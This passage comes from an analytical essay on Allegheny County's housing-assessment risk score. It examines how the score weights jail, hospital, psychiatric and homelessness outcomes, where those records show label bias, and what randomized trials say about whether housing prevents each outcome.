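The county names all three as possible future work for the street score, and they could change that score a great deal. Among the 1,000 people with the highest overdose predictions, 3.3% died of an overdose within a year. If each death takes away 35 years of healthy life, the average loss is about 1.2 years per person. Among the 1,000 people with the highest jail predictions, 62.3% had a booking, so each booking would have to take away almost two years of healthy life for the average loss to be the same. If a death is valued at $10 million, each booking would have to do about $530,000 of harm. Few people would say a booking does that much harm, yet overdose has the lowest weight in the current score.

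The county says its current method works because it identifies people at risk of all four outcomes. That is a reason to trust the predictions, but it doesn't show that the method makes the right trade-offs between the outcomes.

These scales were designed mainly for death and illness, so someone would have to invent a figure for a week in jail or a night in a shelter. QALYs also have a well-known problem with disability. If a year with a disability scores less than a year in full health, preventing a disabled person's death counts for less. In the data for the 2026 AHA, 82% of assessments were of people who reported a disability.

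### Weights from later outcomes

Another approach is to choose one long-term outcome and weight each short-term event by how strongly it predicts that outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) presents a method of this kind for estimating a programme's long-term effects without waiting years. The index is a prediction of the long-term outcome from several short-term ones, based on older data. In a job-training experiment in California, a year and a half of employment records was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

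A housing agency could borrow the first step. Suppose that 60% of past applicants with neither a jail booking nor a shelter stay were in stable housing five years later, compared with 45% of those with only a jail booking and 50% of those with only a shelter stay. The weights would be the differences from 60%, which are 15 for a jail booking and 10 for a shelter stay, so x would be 1.5 and Dana would rank first.

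Someone still has to choose the long-term outcome, and choosing survival might give different weights from choosing stable housing. The weights would also reflect associations, which can mislead. For example, if emergency visits lead to treatment that keeps people alive, those visits could look harmless in the data.

The original method also assumes that a programme affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term ones. That is doubtful for housing. An apartment where someone can sleep and store medication might add years to their life without changing whether they go to jail next year.

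### Weights from past decisions

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, estimate how much each household benefits from a programme, then look for the values that would justify its actual allocation. Those values can include weights on different outcomes as well as on different people. They applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave priority to Indigenous households. Once the researchers accounted for these households benefiting more than others, the allocation implied a lower weight on their welfare.

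The same reasoning works for Dana and Ruth. If staff kept choosing people like Ruth over people like Dana, and an apartment prevented the same share of both events, their choices would imply that x is below 1.

But past choices may have little to do with anyone's values. Allegheny County once served people in the order they called, and later had a rule that put some better-off families ahead of families in greater need. Weights inferred from those years would repeat those mistakes. Individual staff may also have made different choices, and when the county modelled which assessments led to housing, it included the caseworker's identity among the predictors.

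### Asking people

An agency could show people two applicants like Dana and Ruth, ask who should get the apartment, and change the percentages until the choice becomes hard. The percentages at that point show how much weight people give one outcome relative to the other.

Johnston and colleagues describe work by Vayanos and colleagues (2020) on an algorithm that learns how policymakers would trade efficiency against fairness in housing. Lee and colleagues (2019) used a voting method to decide how an algorithm should match donated food with the organisations that needed it.

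Kuo and colleagues warn that such methods accept only answers that a computer can use. Someone who thinks the county should build more homes, or predict something else, can't say so by choosing between Dana and Ruth.

The answers also depend on who is asked. Taxpayers have a claim to be heard because they pay for the housing, but many people associate homelessness with crime and danger. They might give jail bookings a high weight to protect themselves, or a low one because they think people who go to jail deserve less help. Neither reason has much to do with how a booking harms the person booked. People who have been homeless know more about these harms, but they may disagree with each other, and some have a personal stake in the weights because they are waiting for the same apartments.

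### What workers and homeless people said

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people about a tool they call the Housing Allocation Algorithm. They don't name the county, but the tool has the same outcomes, scale and predecessor as the AHA, so it is almost certainly the AHA. Twelve participants were or had been homeless, five worked for nonprofit providers, and four were county outreach workers who used the tool.

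The researchers turned the county's technical reports into eight short comic strips, each about one stage of building the tool. In one strip, they asked how to predict whether someone would come to harm. Participants gave their own ideas and responded to anonymous comments from others before seeing what the designers had done. The sessions lasted 108 minutes on average.

Many participants criticised the choice of outcomes. One formerly homeless man thought the tool favoured "people that are causing problems for others in society" over those who were suffering without bothering anyone. A county worker described someone who stops going to the emergency room every week because they have moved into a tent, so their record looks better even though their health has probably got worse. Some participants rejected the idea of ranking people for housing at all.

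Their suggestions differed. One provider wanted the county to judge the tool by whether people kept stable housing and found satisfying work. Another thought that a young woman on her first nights alone on the street could be in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, and said the tool would give her a very low score. Adding future homelessness to the score moves it closer to what the first provider wanted, but it may not help the young woman, because she has little history of homelessness for a model to use.

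The study addressed the outcomes directly, but the published findings include no view on how much each outcome should count. Participants could hardly have formed one from experience. A county worker said the developers had told a supervisor "don't ask what's in the sausage". One provider said that under the old questionnaire there had been a chance at least once a year to discuss which questions to ask.

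Twenty-one people cannot represent everyone in the queue. The researchers recruited the homeless participants through county workers and service providers, so people who avoid services were probably the hardest to reach. Still, the study shows that people without technical training can criticise a model's outcomes in detail once someone explains them.

### The county's focus groups

The county had held its own discussions before the launch. The *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Report on Client Focus Groups* (2020), by the county's Department of Human Services, describes five focus groups with 29 shelter residents in January and February 2020. Participants preferred the new process to the long questionnaire, provided the data were accurate and the county guarded against bias.

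The printed discussion guide has questions about what people thought of the old and new processes, what information they wanted from staff, and how they felt about the use of their records. It has none about which harms the score should predict or how much each should count. When the discussions took place, the designers had already built models for the harms and presented them on a poster. One participant raised the issue anyway, pointing out that people go to hospital for shelter as well as for treatment.

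The guide also instructed staff to tell participants that feedback from experts had been "very supportive so far", which was likely to discourage criticism.

### Policymakers in Los Angeles

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who influence how Los Angeles matches homeless people with housing. Some of the interviewees had been homeless. To make the discussion concrete, the researchers showed them a tool that assigns people to queues for different kinds of help so that as many as possible leave homelessness.

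The tool had two versions, one that gave racial groups equal rates of permanent supportive housing and one that gave them equal rates of leaving homelessness. The policymakers were open to such a tool if it was well designed and staff used it alongside their own judgement, but they did not agree on a design.

The interviews therefore dealt with one real trade-off, between two kinds of fairness. But the tool had a single goal, so the policymakers had no weights on jail, hospital stays and homelessness to discuss.

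### How Allegheny County decided

In the main text of its 2020 methodology paper, the Centre for Social Data Analytics explains why it combined three models but does not argue for giving them equal points, even though it criticises the VI-SPDAT for its unexplained weights.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services consulted widely, listing 14 meetings between October 2018 and May 2020 with service providers, researchers, federal officials, its own staff, the local homelessness board and shelter residents. It describes most of them as presentations about why the county was building the tool, how it worked or when it would launch, and does not mention weights in any entry. The outside audit by Castillo and colleagues focused on whether the score treated groups fairly.

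The county added homelessness to the 2026 score because it believes its housing programmes "effectively eliminate" that risk. This supports giving homelessness some weight, but neither the methodology report nor the county's January 2026 FAQ explains why the weight is half.

The county's belief about housing could justify a high weight. If all four events were equally bad, but housing prevented four times as large a share of homelessness as of jail bookings, an exchange rate of about four to one would be reasonable. That is close to the rate the formula produces. The county doesn't make this argument in either document, and to make it, the county would need good estimates of how much housing prevents each event.

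Three county employees wrote the methodology report, and the two outside reviewers were Bryan Wilder of Carnegie Mellon University and Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. Vaithianathan had led the original tool's implementation, and so knew the tool well but was not seeing it for the first time. The county's list of meetings ends in May 2020, even though the county updated the document containing it in January 2026. Staff may have consulted people about the new weights, but there is no record of it in either document.

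The county was more open to advice on the street score. In May and June 2024 it held five meetings with a working group of doctors, outreach leaders and others to get advice on how to combine the predictions. The team tried to maximise the share of top-ranked people who had at least one of the four events, and also checked its lists against people whom practitioners had referred. Outreach workers later reviewed the names, and the county used their comments to refine the model. This process was better, though it relied mostly on professionals. Three outside reviewers read the final report, but the only physician among them did not review the methodology.

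A similar process for the AHA would not require anyone to understand standardised scores or random forests. The county could ask its homelessness board and groups of shelter residents whether one person's return to a shelter should count as much as four people's jail bookings. It could then publish their answers, the weights it chose, and its reasons for any difference between the two.

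## Do jail bookings and hospital visits measure need?

Choosing weights carefully is of little use if the recorded events are poor signs of harm. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a thought experiment for finding such problems, the Oracle Test, in which one imagines a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and asks what worries remain. A perfect model for the AHA would correctly predict who will go to jail, hospital or a shelter next year, but it would still give the lowest score to someone with untreated diabetes who never met a police officer, a doctor or an outreach worker that year.

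Guerdan and colleagues list five ways in which a recorded outcome can mislead. Four arise because past decisions, such as who got housing, change or hide later outcomes. The fifth, measurement error, would exist even without those decisions.

### From harm to record

In its simplest form, the problem is a multiplication:

chance of a recorded event = chance of the harm × chance that the harm leaves a record

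Suppose two groups of 1,000 people are equally healthy. In each group, 200 people have a 60% chance of a medical crisis next year and 800 have a 10% chance. Group A lives near a hospital and goes there in 80% of crises. Group B lives two bus rides from a hospital and goes to one in 50% of crises.

| | Chance of a crisis | Chance that a crisis leads to a visit | Chance of a recorded visit |
|---|---|---|---|
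| Group A, high risk (200 people) | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Group B, high risk (200 people) | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Group A, low risk (800 people) | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Group B, low risk (800 people) | 10% | 50% | 5% |

If the county has 200 homes and ranks people by an accurate prediction of recorded visits, all 200 go to group A. This is label bias, which means that the error in the record differs between groups with the same need. The AUC doesn't detect this bias because it compares predictions with the same faulty records. If everyone went to hospital in only half of their crises, the predictions would be too low but the ranking would be correct.

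Records can also err in the other direction, as when someone goes to an emergency room for a warm place to sleep. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) allows for both errors. If p is the chance of the harm, β the chance that a real harm leaves no record and α the chance of a record without the harm, then:

chance of a recorded event = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

The paper assumes that α and β do not vary with people's characteristics. Label bias arises when they do.

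### Jail bookings

A jail booking depends on what someone does, but also on whether the police notice and how they respond. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, summarise two studies of the effect of policing. In Seattle, Beckett and colleagues used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Cai and colleagues estimated actual speeding from mobile phone movements, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for differences in speeding. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Fogliato and colleagues, on race and the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes, as evidence that the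 gap between offending and arrest is not random.

Homeless people face an extra risk of arrest because they live in public. Castillo and colleagues point out that many American cities have banned camping, sleeping or begging in public places, and that Pittsburgh tightened its begging rules in 2006. A jail booking can therefore partly reflect homelessness itself, which makes it more useful for deciding who needs a home.

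Bail practice affects the score because the 2020 jail model used the number of months a person had spent in jail as a predictor. If two people are arrested for the same offence, one may post bail and leave the next day while the other waits three months in jail for a hearing. The second person then has more jail time on record and probably a higher predicted risk.

Research on arrest as a measure of offending applies only indirectly to the AHA, because the county isn't trying to predict crime. The tool's designers chose bookings to represent involvement with the criminal justice system, which they regarded as a harm. Booking records are nearly complete for that purpose, though they omit bookings in other counties. Even a booking that happened because police patrol a man's block every night can harm him, for example if he loses his job.

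Differences in policing cause errors when jail bookings are used to measure need more broadly, as they are in the county. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics, one principle behind the county's 2020 housing rules was that "need is measured by AHA score and history of chronic homelessness". Under that principle, someone who sleeps in a heavily policed area can rank ahead of someone just as badly off who sleeps where there is less policing.

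### Emergency visits and psychiatric stays

The AHA's designers acknowledged that people without transport may not reach an emergency room, and that those who do get there may be at less risk of poor health than people who need care but can't go as often.

The outcome requires at least four visits in a year, and a threshold like this can magnify differences in access. Suppose two people each have six crises in a year. The first has an 80% chance of going to hospital in each crisis and the second has a 50% chance, with each decision independent of the others. The first then has a 90% chance of reaching four visits, and the second has a 34% chance.

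The county also has no record of a psychiatric stay unless Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, paid for it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services had 18,008 assessments for the 2026 score, but only 13,673 were of people enrolled in Medicaid that year. It trained both health models on those 13,673 and left out the other 24%. This was better than assuming that the people left out had received no hospital care.

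The county says the Medicaid group is demographically very similar to the full group. That is true of the two largest racial groups, since the health models' training data include 82% of the assessments of Black people and 79% of those of white people. But the data include only 16% of the assessments of people whose race the county lists as "other" (99 of 613). Some of this gap may come from record-keeping, because nearly everyone whose race is missing is also outside the Medicaid group.

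People left out of the training data still have to be scored. Castillo and colleagues report that the 2020 system gave a person with no health records a 0 for each health predictor. Someone whose private insurer had paid for three psychiatric admissions therefore got the same health values as someone who had never been ill.

### Shelter and outreach contact

The 2026 score gives half its weight to a homelessness outcome that also depends on contact with services. A shelter stay requires a free bed and a person willing to take it, and an outreach contact requires a worker to find someone. People sleeping in cars are easy to miss. Even the county's annual census of homeless people excludes those staying with friends because they have nowhere else to go.

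Unequal recording could produce large differences between groups. In the county's data, 38% of men and 26% of women were recorded as homeless within a year of assessment. Men may have been homeless more often, but the figures would be the same if half of each group had been homeless and the records had captured 76% of the homeless men and 52% of the homeless women. If women more often stay with friends to avoid shelters, part of the gap is a recording error, and there is no way to tell from the records how much.

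In tests on new applicants in spring 2025, 19.0% of people who scored 10 on the updated AHA had a shelter or outreach contact within two weeks, compared with 8.3% of everyone assessed. This is good evidence that the score predicts these contacts, but it provides no information about people who were homeless without having any.

### When cost stood in for illness

The best-known case of label bias comes from health care, where researchers could compare the proxy with a more direct measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

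Obermeyer and colleagues obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, and compared them with the number of chronic illnesses in each patient's medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

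The study's averages for the whole sample help explain why. The last two columns below show each average divided by the average number of chronic illnesses, which was 1.20 for white patients and 1.90 for Black patients.

| Per patient per year | White | Black | White, per illness | Black, per illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | $6,280 | $4,440 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
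| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Care for Black patients cost more on average, but they were much sicker, and their care cost about 29% less per illness. An algorithm can predict those costs accurately for both groups and still underestimate how ill Black patients are. Lack of insurance can't explain the cost gap, because every patient in the sample had commercial insurance or Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people.

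The researchers simulated a programme without this bias. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original 17.7% would have looked generous if compared only with the Black share of the sample, which was about 12%.

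A real model probably wouldn't reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital can't know in advance. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and colleagues also tried predicting other outcomes, and judged each by how much it reduced the extra illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score. In the hospital experiment in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, changing the target moved the Black share of selected patients by more than ten percentage points, a large effect but much smaller than in the simulation.

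The AHA's emergency room outcome may not have the same bias. Black patients in this sample had slightly more emergency visits per illness than white patients, even though they had far fewer outpatient visits. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* similarly reports that when Black and white patients cost the same, more of the Black patients' costs tended to come from care such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes. A model that predicted emergency visits might therefore have overestimated Black patients' illness relative to white patients'. The direction of the bias depends on the record, the place and the people, so Allegheny County would have to measure it locally.

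### When another predictor makes the ranking worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding information can make a predictive model worse when the outcome it predicts is a biased proxy, although people who build these models usually assume that more information can only help.

Two people can have the same arrest record when only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may be more likely to be arrested. In this case, a model that includes the neighbourhood predicts arrests better, and offending worse, than a model that leaves it out.

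The same can happen with hospital visits. Suppose two applicants each went to the emergency room three times last year. The first lives nearby and goes in 80% of crises, and the second lives far away and goes in 50%. The first then probably had about 3.75 crises and the second about 6. Suppose also that the average is 2 crises a year, and that people tend to move halfway back towards it the next year.

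| | Visits last year | Likely crises last year | Expected crises next year | Expected visits next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives near the hospital | 3 | 3.75 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Lives far away | 3 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

A model that uses only past visits ranks the two applicants equally. If it also uses their distance from the hospital, it correctly predicts more visits for the first applicant and so ranks the healthier person first.

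If a predictor rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse, when the other predictors are held constant, leaving it out of the model improves predictions of the true outcome. The proof covers models in which the predictor has a linear effect. If the record differs from the truth only by random noise, more information generally helps.

An agency can't observe the true outcome, so it has to assume which case applies. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved predictions of offending if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and with the same record, but worsened them if they assumed that those people were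 sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

In their preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues, which includes a measure of illness. One model predicted costs from 150 facts about each patient, including demographics and past spending. Another used only the 128 facts about current health. For every programme size they tested, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and more Black patients. Both models predicted the wrong outcome, but the smaller one had less information about who tends to get expensive care.

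The AHA's 2020 models did not use race. The county's 2026 report lists race and ethnicity among 30 demographic facts that the new models could use, and the homelessness model kept 29 of them, so it must use at least one of the two. This change could make the ranking by true need better or worse. If Black applicants with a given history are more likely than others to appear in shelter records, but no more likely to be homeless, including race makes the ranking worse. The model's AUC for shelter and outreach contact can't show whether the ranking got better or worse.

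### Do several proxies cancel out each other's errors?

The AHA's designers knew that their proxies could be biased, and gave this as a reason to "look at a broad set of indicators". The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a man who avoids hospitals may still appear in jail records, so a score based on both is less likely to miss him.

But combining records works well only if their errors have different causes. Suppose each of three records misses half of the people in crisis. If the misses are independent, only one person in eight is missing from all three. But if the same people avoid every service, half are still missing, because the second and third records add no one new.

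The same holds for averages. If each proxy has an error with a variance of 1, and the errors have a correlation of r with each other, the average of k proxies has an error variance of:

(1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

With three proxies and independent errors, the variance falls to 0.33. If r is 0.5, it falls only to 0.67, and even with a thousand proxies it stays just above 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues explain that latent class analysis, a statistical method for inferring an unseen condition from several records, likewise assumes that the records are independent of each other once the true condition is known.

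The AHA's records probably don't meet that condition. The county relies on Medicaid data for both health outcomes, so someone without Medicaid can be missing from both. People often enter psychiatric wards through emergency rooms, so lack of transport can keep someone out of both. Someone who has just moved to the county has no local history, though staff can interview newcomers instead. A person who distrusts officials may avoid hospitals, shelters and outreach workers.

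Errors can also run in opposite directions and cancel out across a group. Castillo and colleagues report that the designers found a marked racial gap in the top tenth for jail risk, with more Black people in it, but a less significant gap in the combined score. One possible explanation is that heavy policing raised Black residents' jail predictions while poor access to care lowered their health predictions. But even if the two errors balanced on average, the health models would still understate the need of a Black woman who can't get to a doctor, and if she has never been arrested, the jail model would not make up for it.

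Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts others. The AHA's emergency and psychiatric models predict each other's outcomes fairly well. This is some evidence of a common underlying need, but it is weaker because both outcomes come from the same insurance records.

### What deaths can and can't reveal

Deaths are a better check than another service contact because they don't depend on access to services, although the county may miss people who die elsewhere.

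The death rate among people scoring 8 to 10 was almost the same under the updated score (4.4%) as under the previous one (4.5%). If about 30% of the 18,008 assessments scored 8 to 10, there were roughly 240 deaths in each group, a difference of about five deaths. Overdoses caused more than half of the deaths in both groups, and the death rate from all other causes was 2.0% in both.

This result suggests that giving homelessness half the weight in the update did not push the frailest people down the list overall. That was a risk because, in 2020, the people whom the homelessness models ranked highest were no more likely to die than anyone else.

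But the comparison is a weak test for label bias because it covers only people who scored high. Someone the records miss will usually score low under both versions, so if she dies, her death will usually appear in neither figure.

The design that Obermeyer and colleagues used would be a better test. They compared groups of patients with the same score and found that one group was sicker. Allegheny County could compare death rates in the same way, for example between assessments of people enrolled in Medicaid and the 4,335 assessments of people who were not. It would have to account for differences in age, and with so few deaths it could detect only large gaps. But if people without Medicaid who scored 4 died as often as enrolled people of the same age who scored 8, that would be strong evidence that the score underestimated risk for people without Medicaid.

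## Does housing prevent the outcomes the score predicts?

Records and death rates can show who is in danger, but not whether an apartment would make them safer. Suppose an agency somehow knew four people's chances of a jail booking next year, both if they stayed homeless and if they got an apartment:

| | If still homeless | If housed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
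| Bea | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Carl | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Denise | 10% | 5% | 5 points |

The first column is risk, which the AHA is meant to estimate, and the last is the treatment effect, the difference an apartment makes. Amir has old warrants, which the police will serve wherever he lives, while Bea and Carl mostly get arrested for sleeping in parks. If two apartments are free, ranking by risk gives them to Amir and Bea and keeps 0.55 people out of jail on average. Ranking by treatment effect gives them to Bea and Carl instead, which raises the average to 0.75.

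Risk is still informative, because housing can't prevent a booking that wouldn't have happened without it. Housing can lower Denise's risk by 10 points at most. If housing prevented the same share of everyone's bookings, ranking people by risk would give the same order as ranking them by how much housing would help. A risk score is therefore safest for an outcome that housing prevents almost completely. Trials that offered housing by lottery provide the best evidence on which outcomes those are.

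### What the trials found

Two of the trials tested permanent supportive housing. *A randomized trial of permanent supportive housing for chronically homeless persons* (Raven, Niedzwiecki and Kushel, 2020) enrolled 423 adults in Santa Clara County, California. A scoring tool had selected them as likely to keep using hospitals and jail heavily, so they probably resemble people with high scores on the 2020 AHA. Of those offered housing, 86% got it, but so did 36% of the comparison group, through other programmes.

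The Urban Institute and its partners followed 724 people in Denver, and 79% of those offered housing moved in. To qualify, a person needed at least eight arrests in three years, including three when they had no address or gave a shelter's address, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website.

The table compares everyone offered housing with everyone in the comparison group. The Denver figures cover three years, or two for emergency visits.

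| Outcome | Santa Clara County (95% interval) | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Days in shelter | 70% fewer (47% to 83% fewer) | 35% fewer |
| Jail stays | 1% more (27% fewer to 40% more) | 30% fewer |
| Emergency room visits | 15% fewer (33% fewer to 8% more) | 40% fewer |

Results are most consistent for homelessness, and they extend to help with rent. The Family Options Study randomly assigned 2,282 families in shelters to different kinds of help. *What Interventions Work Best for Families Who Experience Homelessness?* (Gubits, Shinn and colleagues, 2018) reports that priority for a long-term rent subsidy reduced homelessness.

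The study's results were weaker for short-term subsidies, which are closer to rapid rehousing. Priority for a short-term subsidy lowered shelter entries by 14%, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Only 60% of the families with priority used the subsidy, and 24% of the comparison families got similar help. Blackwell and Gross (2026), in *Does Rapid Re-Housing Reduce Homelessness?*, divide the 14% by this 36-point gap and estimate a 39% reduction for families who used a subsidy because they had priority.

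A newer trial supports the larger estimate, though its participants were single adults. Ortuzar, Phillips and Sullivan (2025), in *The Impact of Temporary Rental Subsidies on Homelessness*, studied 733 people in Santa Clara County with VI-SPDAT scores from 4 to 7, the usual range for rapid rehousing. Between 6 and 18 months after the subsidy lottery, 38% of the comparison group entered a programme for homeless people. The rate was 12 percentage points lower among those offered a subsidy. In the following year, when most subsidies had ended, it was still 9 points lower, according to preliminary results for 71% of the sample.

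The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that its housing programmes "effectively eliminate" the risk of future homelessness. For supportive housing, that is only a moderate exaggeration. In the Santa Clara trial, people offered housing spent about 16% of their time without it, compared with 80% for the comparison group. They had just under a third as many shelter days as the comparison group. The figure would have been about a fifth if nobody had used a shelter while housed and shelter use had otherwise been proportional to time without housing.

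The claim is less accurate for temporary subsidies. Only about half of the people whom Ortuzar and colleagues offered a subsidy received any money within six months. If the offer helped only those who received money, it lowered their risk by about 26 percentage points, which would reduce a 38% risk to 12% but not eliminate it.

The effect may not last for everyone, either. Blackwell and Gross compared people in Los Angeles County who found an apartment through rapid rehousing with people who joined the same programme in the same month and did not find one. Over four years, 39.6% of single people without an apartment returned to a shelter or had contact with an outreach team, and finding one lowered this by 11.8 percentage points. The difference had faded for single people by the third year after the year they enrolled, but it persisted for families. Apartments were not assigned at random,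 and people who can persuade a landlord to rent to them may also be better at keeping a home. Blackwell and Gross put the effect between 3 and 20 percentage points, depending on how strict the comparison was.

### Jail, hospitals and deaths

The two supportive housing trials seem to disagree about jail, and the reason may be the difference between Amir and Bea. Raven and colleagues suggest that some people in Santa Clara were jailed on old warrants once they had an address. Denver's trial chose people whom the police kept arresting while they were homeless, and it screened out those with recent open felony cases. Housing is more likely to prevent arrests for living outside than arrests for something that has already happened. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because more than a third of Santa Clara's comparison group got housing, which would hide some of the effect, and the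 trial's interval includes reductions of up to 27%.

Even the Denver trial didn't measure the AHA's outcome directly. It counted jail stays, whereas the county records whether someone had at least one booking in a year. A reduction of 30%, or almost two stays, implies an average of about six stays over three years in the comparison group and a little over four among people offered housing, which is still more than one a year. Many people could therefore have had fewer stays without any change in the yes-or-no outcome the score predicts.

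Emergency visits raise the same difficulty. Denver's reduction of six visits, or 40%, implies a fall from roughly 15 to 9 over two years. That is still 4.5 a year, above the AHA's threshold of four. The reduction is plausible. Besides the Denver result, Raven and colleagues cite two related trials that found significantly fewer emergency visits, including At Home/Chez Soi, a large Canadian trial of housing for homeless people with mental illness. In Los Angeles, Blackwell and Gross found less emergency room use among families who got an apartment but no clear change among single people.

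The evidence on psychiatric stays is the weakest. People offered housing in Santa Clara had 27% fewer stays, but the interval runs from 64% fewer to 45% more. Participants had only about one stay for every four people in the two years before they enrolled, so the trial had little chance of detecting a change. In the two related trials, psychiatric admissions went up.

More psychiatric admissions among housed people could mean that they are getting care they need. A case manager can notice when a tenant stops eating or starts hearing voices. In Santa Clara, visits to the psychiatric emergency room fell by 38% while outpatient mental health visits nearly doubled, which looks like better care. If housing sometimes leads to admissions that people needed, treating every psychiatric stay as a bad outcome would count those admissions as harm.

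The Santa Clara trial is also relevant to using death rates to choose outcomes. Among people offered housing, 37 of 199 died (19%), compared with 33 of 224 in the comparison group (15%). That difference could easily be chance, and Raven and colleagues may have missed some deaths in the comparison group. The scoring tool identified people at high risk of death, but there was no evidence in the trial that offering them housing reduced that risk.

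The trial also gives reason to doubt projected cost savings. The model built to choose supportive housing tenants in the same county came with a projection that housing would cut service costs by 68% for the people with the highest costs. In the trial, emergency visits were 37% lower in the fourth year than in the first, but they fell in both groups. People whom an agency selects at their worst tend to improve whether or not they get help, and a before-and-after comparison counts all of that improvement as an effect of housing.

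Homelessness is the only one of the four outcomes in the 2026 score that trials consistently show housing prevents. Housing can reduce jail stays among people the police arrest for living outside, and it probably reduces emergency visits somewhat. Nobody has shown that it prevents psychiatric stays.

### Why the county brought homelessness back

In 2020 the AHA's designers decided against predicting homelessness because they could predict it less accurately than the other harms, and because the people with the highest predicted risk of it were no more likely to die. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has since added homelessness because it believes that housing prevents it, and that the people at highest risk are therefore the "most likely to be helped". If housing removed the whole risk, ranking people by risk of homelessness would be the same as ranking them by benefit.

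The old score failed by that standard, with an AUC for homelessness of 0.54, barely better than chance. The update raised the AUC to 0.68.

Better prediction can't explain why the county changed its mind. The new homelessness model has an AUC of 0.71, and the best of the three models rejected in 2020 had 0.72. But that 2020 model predicted contact with a shelter or outreach team in at least four separate months, while the new one predicts any contact within a year. The 2020 model with the most similar target predicted any contact after the first 60 days and had an AUC of 0.67. Part of the improvement from 0.67 may come from dropping the 60-day gap, because shelter use is easy to predict for someone already in a shelter.

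Dropping the gap also makes the outcome a worse guide to what housing can prevent. In the county's training data, 9.3% of people had a shelter or outreach contact within two weeks of their assessment and 31.6% had one within a year, so nearly three in ten of those who counted as homeless had a contact in the first two weeks. In both the Santa Clara supportive housing trial and the Los Angeles study, people took an average of 74 days to move in after enrolling. An apartment offered on the day of the assessment would therefore come too late to prevent those early contacts, although many of the same people presumably had later ones too.

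The county now has better data than the first designers had. It trains its models only on people who did not get housing, so getting housing no longer makes someone look as if they were never at risk. It also has more than three times as many assessments.

The county has not applied its new test to the other three outcomes. Psychiatric stays still have a sixth of the weight, though they would be hard to justify if the county chose outcomes by what housing prevents. The trials also don't establish how much more homelessness should count. The current formula gives it three times as many points as each of the other outcomes. If all the events were equally harmful, that ratio would be justified only if housing prevented a much larger share of homelessness than of the others. In Denver the reductions were nearly equal, at 35% for days in shelter and 30% for jail stays, but in Santa Clara days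 in shelter fell by 70% and jail stays did not fall.

### Training a model after the score has changed who gets housed

When housing prevents homelessness among high-scoring applicants, the county's records understate the risk they would face without it. Suppose one group of applicants has a 60% risk of homelessness without housing. Because they score high, half of them get apartments, which lower their risk to 10%, so 35% of the whole group becomes homeless. A second group has a 40% risk, scores low and gets no apartments, so 40% of it becomes homeless. A new model trained on both groups' records would rank the second group higher, even though the first group is at greater risk without housing.

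This is why the Allegheny County Department of Human Services left people who got rapid rehousing or supportive housing out of the training data. The models then estimate the risk someone faces if they stay homeless, which is the first column in the table of Amir, Bea, Carl and Denise. But most of the people who remain in the data have low scores, so the models have few examples of the people it is most important to rank correctly.

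The county's answer was to count some of the remaining people more than once. If e is the chance that someone with a given record gets housing, each person who did not get it counts as:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 − e)

Take 100 people with an e of 0.1 and another 100 with an e of 0.8. About 90 people in the first group miss out on housing, and each counts as 1.11 people. About 20 in the second group miss out, and each counts as 5. Both groups again carry the weight of 100 people. (The county's summary describes the weights as "inversely proportional to the individual's likelihood of assignment", which taken literally would do the reverse. Its fuller explanation gives more weight to people who were likely to get housing, as this formula does.)

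The county estimated e using each person's AHA score, their interview-based score if they had one, whether they were chronically homeless, whether they belonged to a priority group, and which caseworker they had. The method assumes unconfoundedness, which means that among people who are alike on those five facts, whether someone got housing is unrelated to what would have happened to them without it.

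The assumption would hold if luck determined who was housed. Blackwell and Gross describe the assignment of caseworkers in Los Angeles as close to random, and some caseworkers there were better than others at getting their clients into apartments. If caseworkers in Allegheny County differ in the same way, luck also partly determines who gets housed there.

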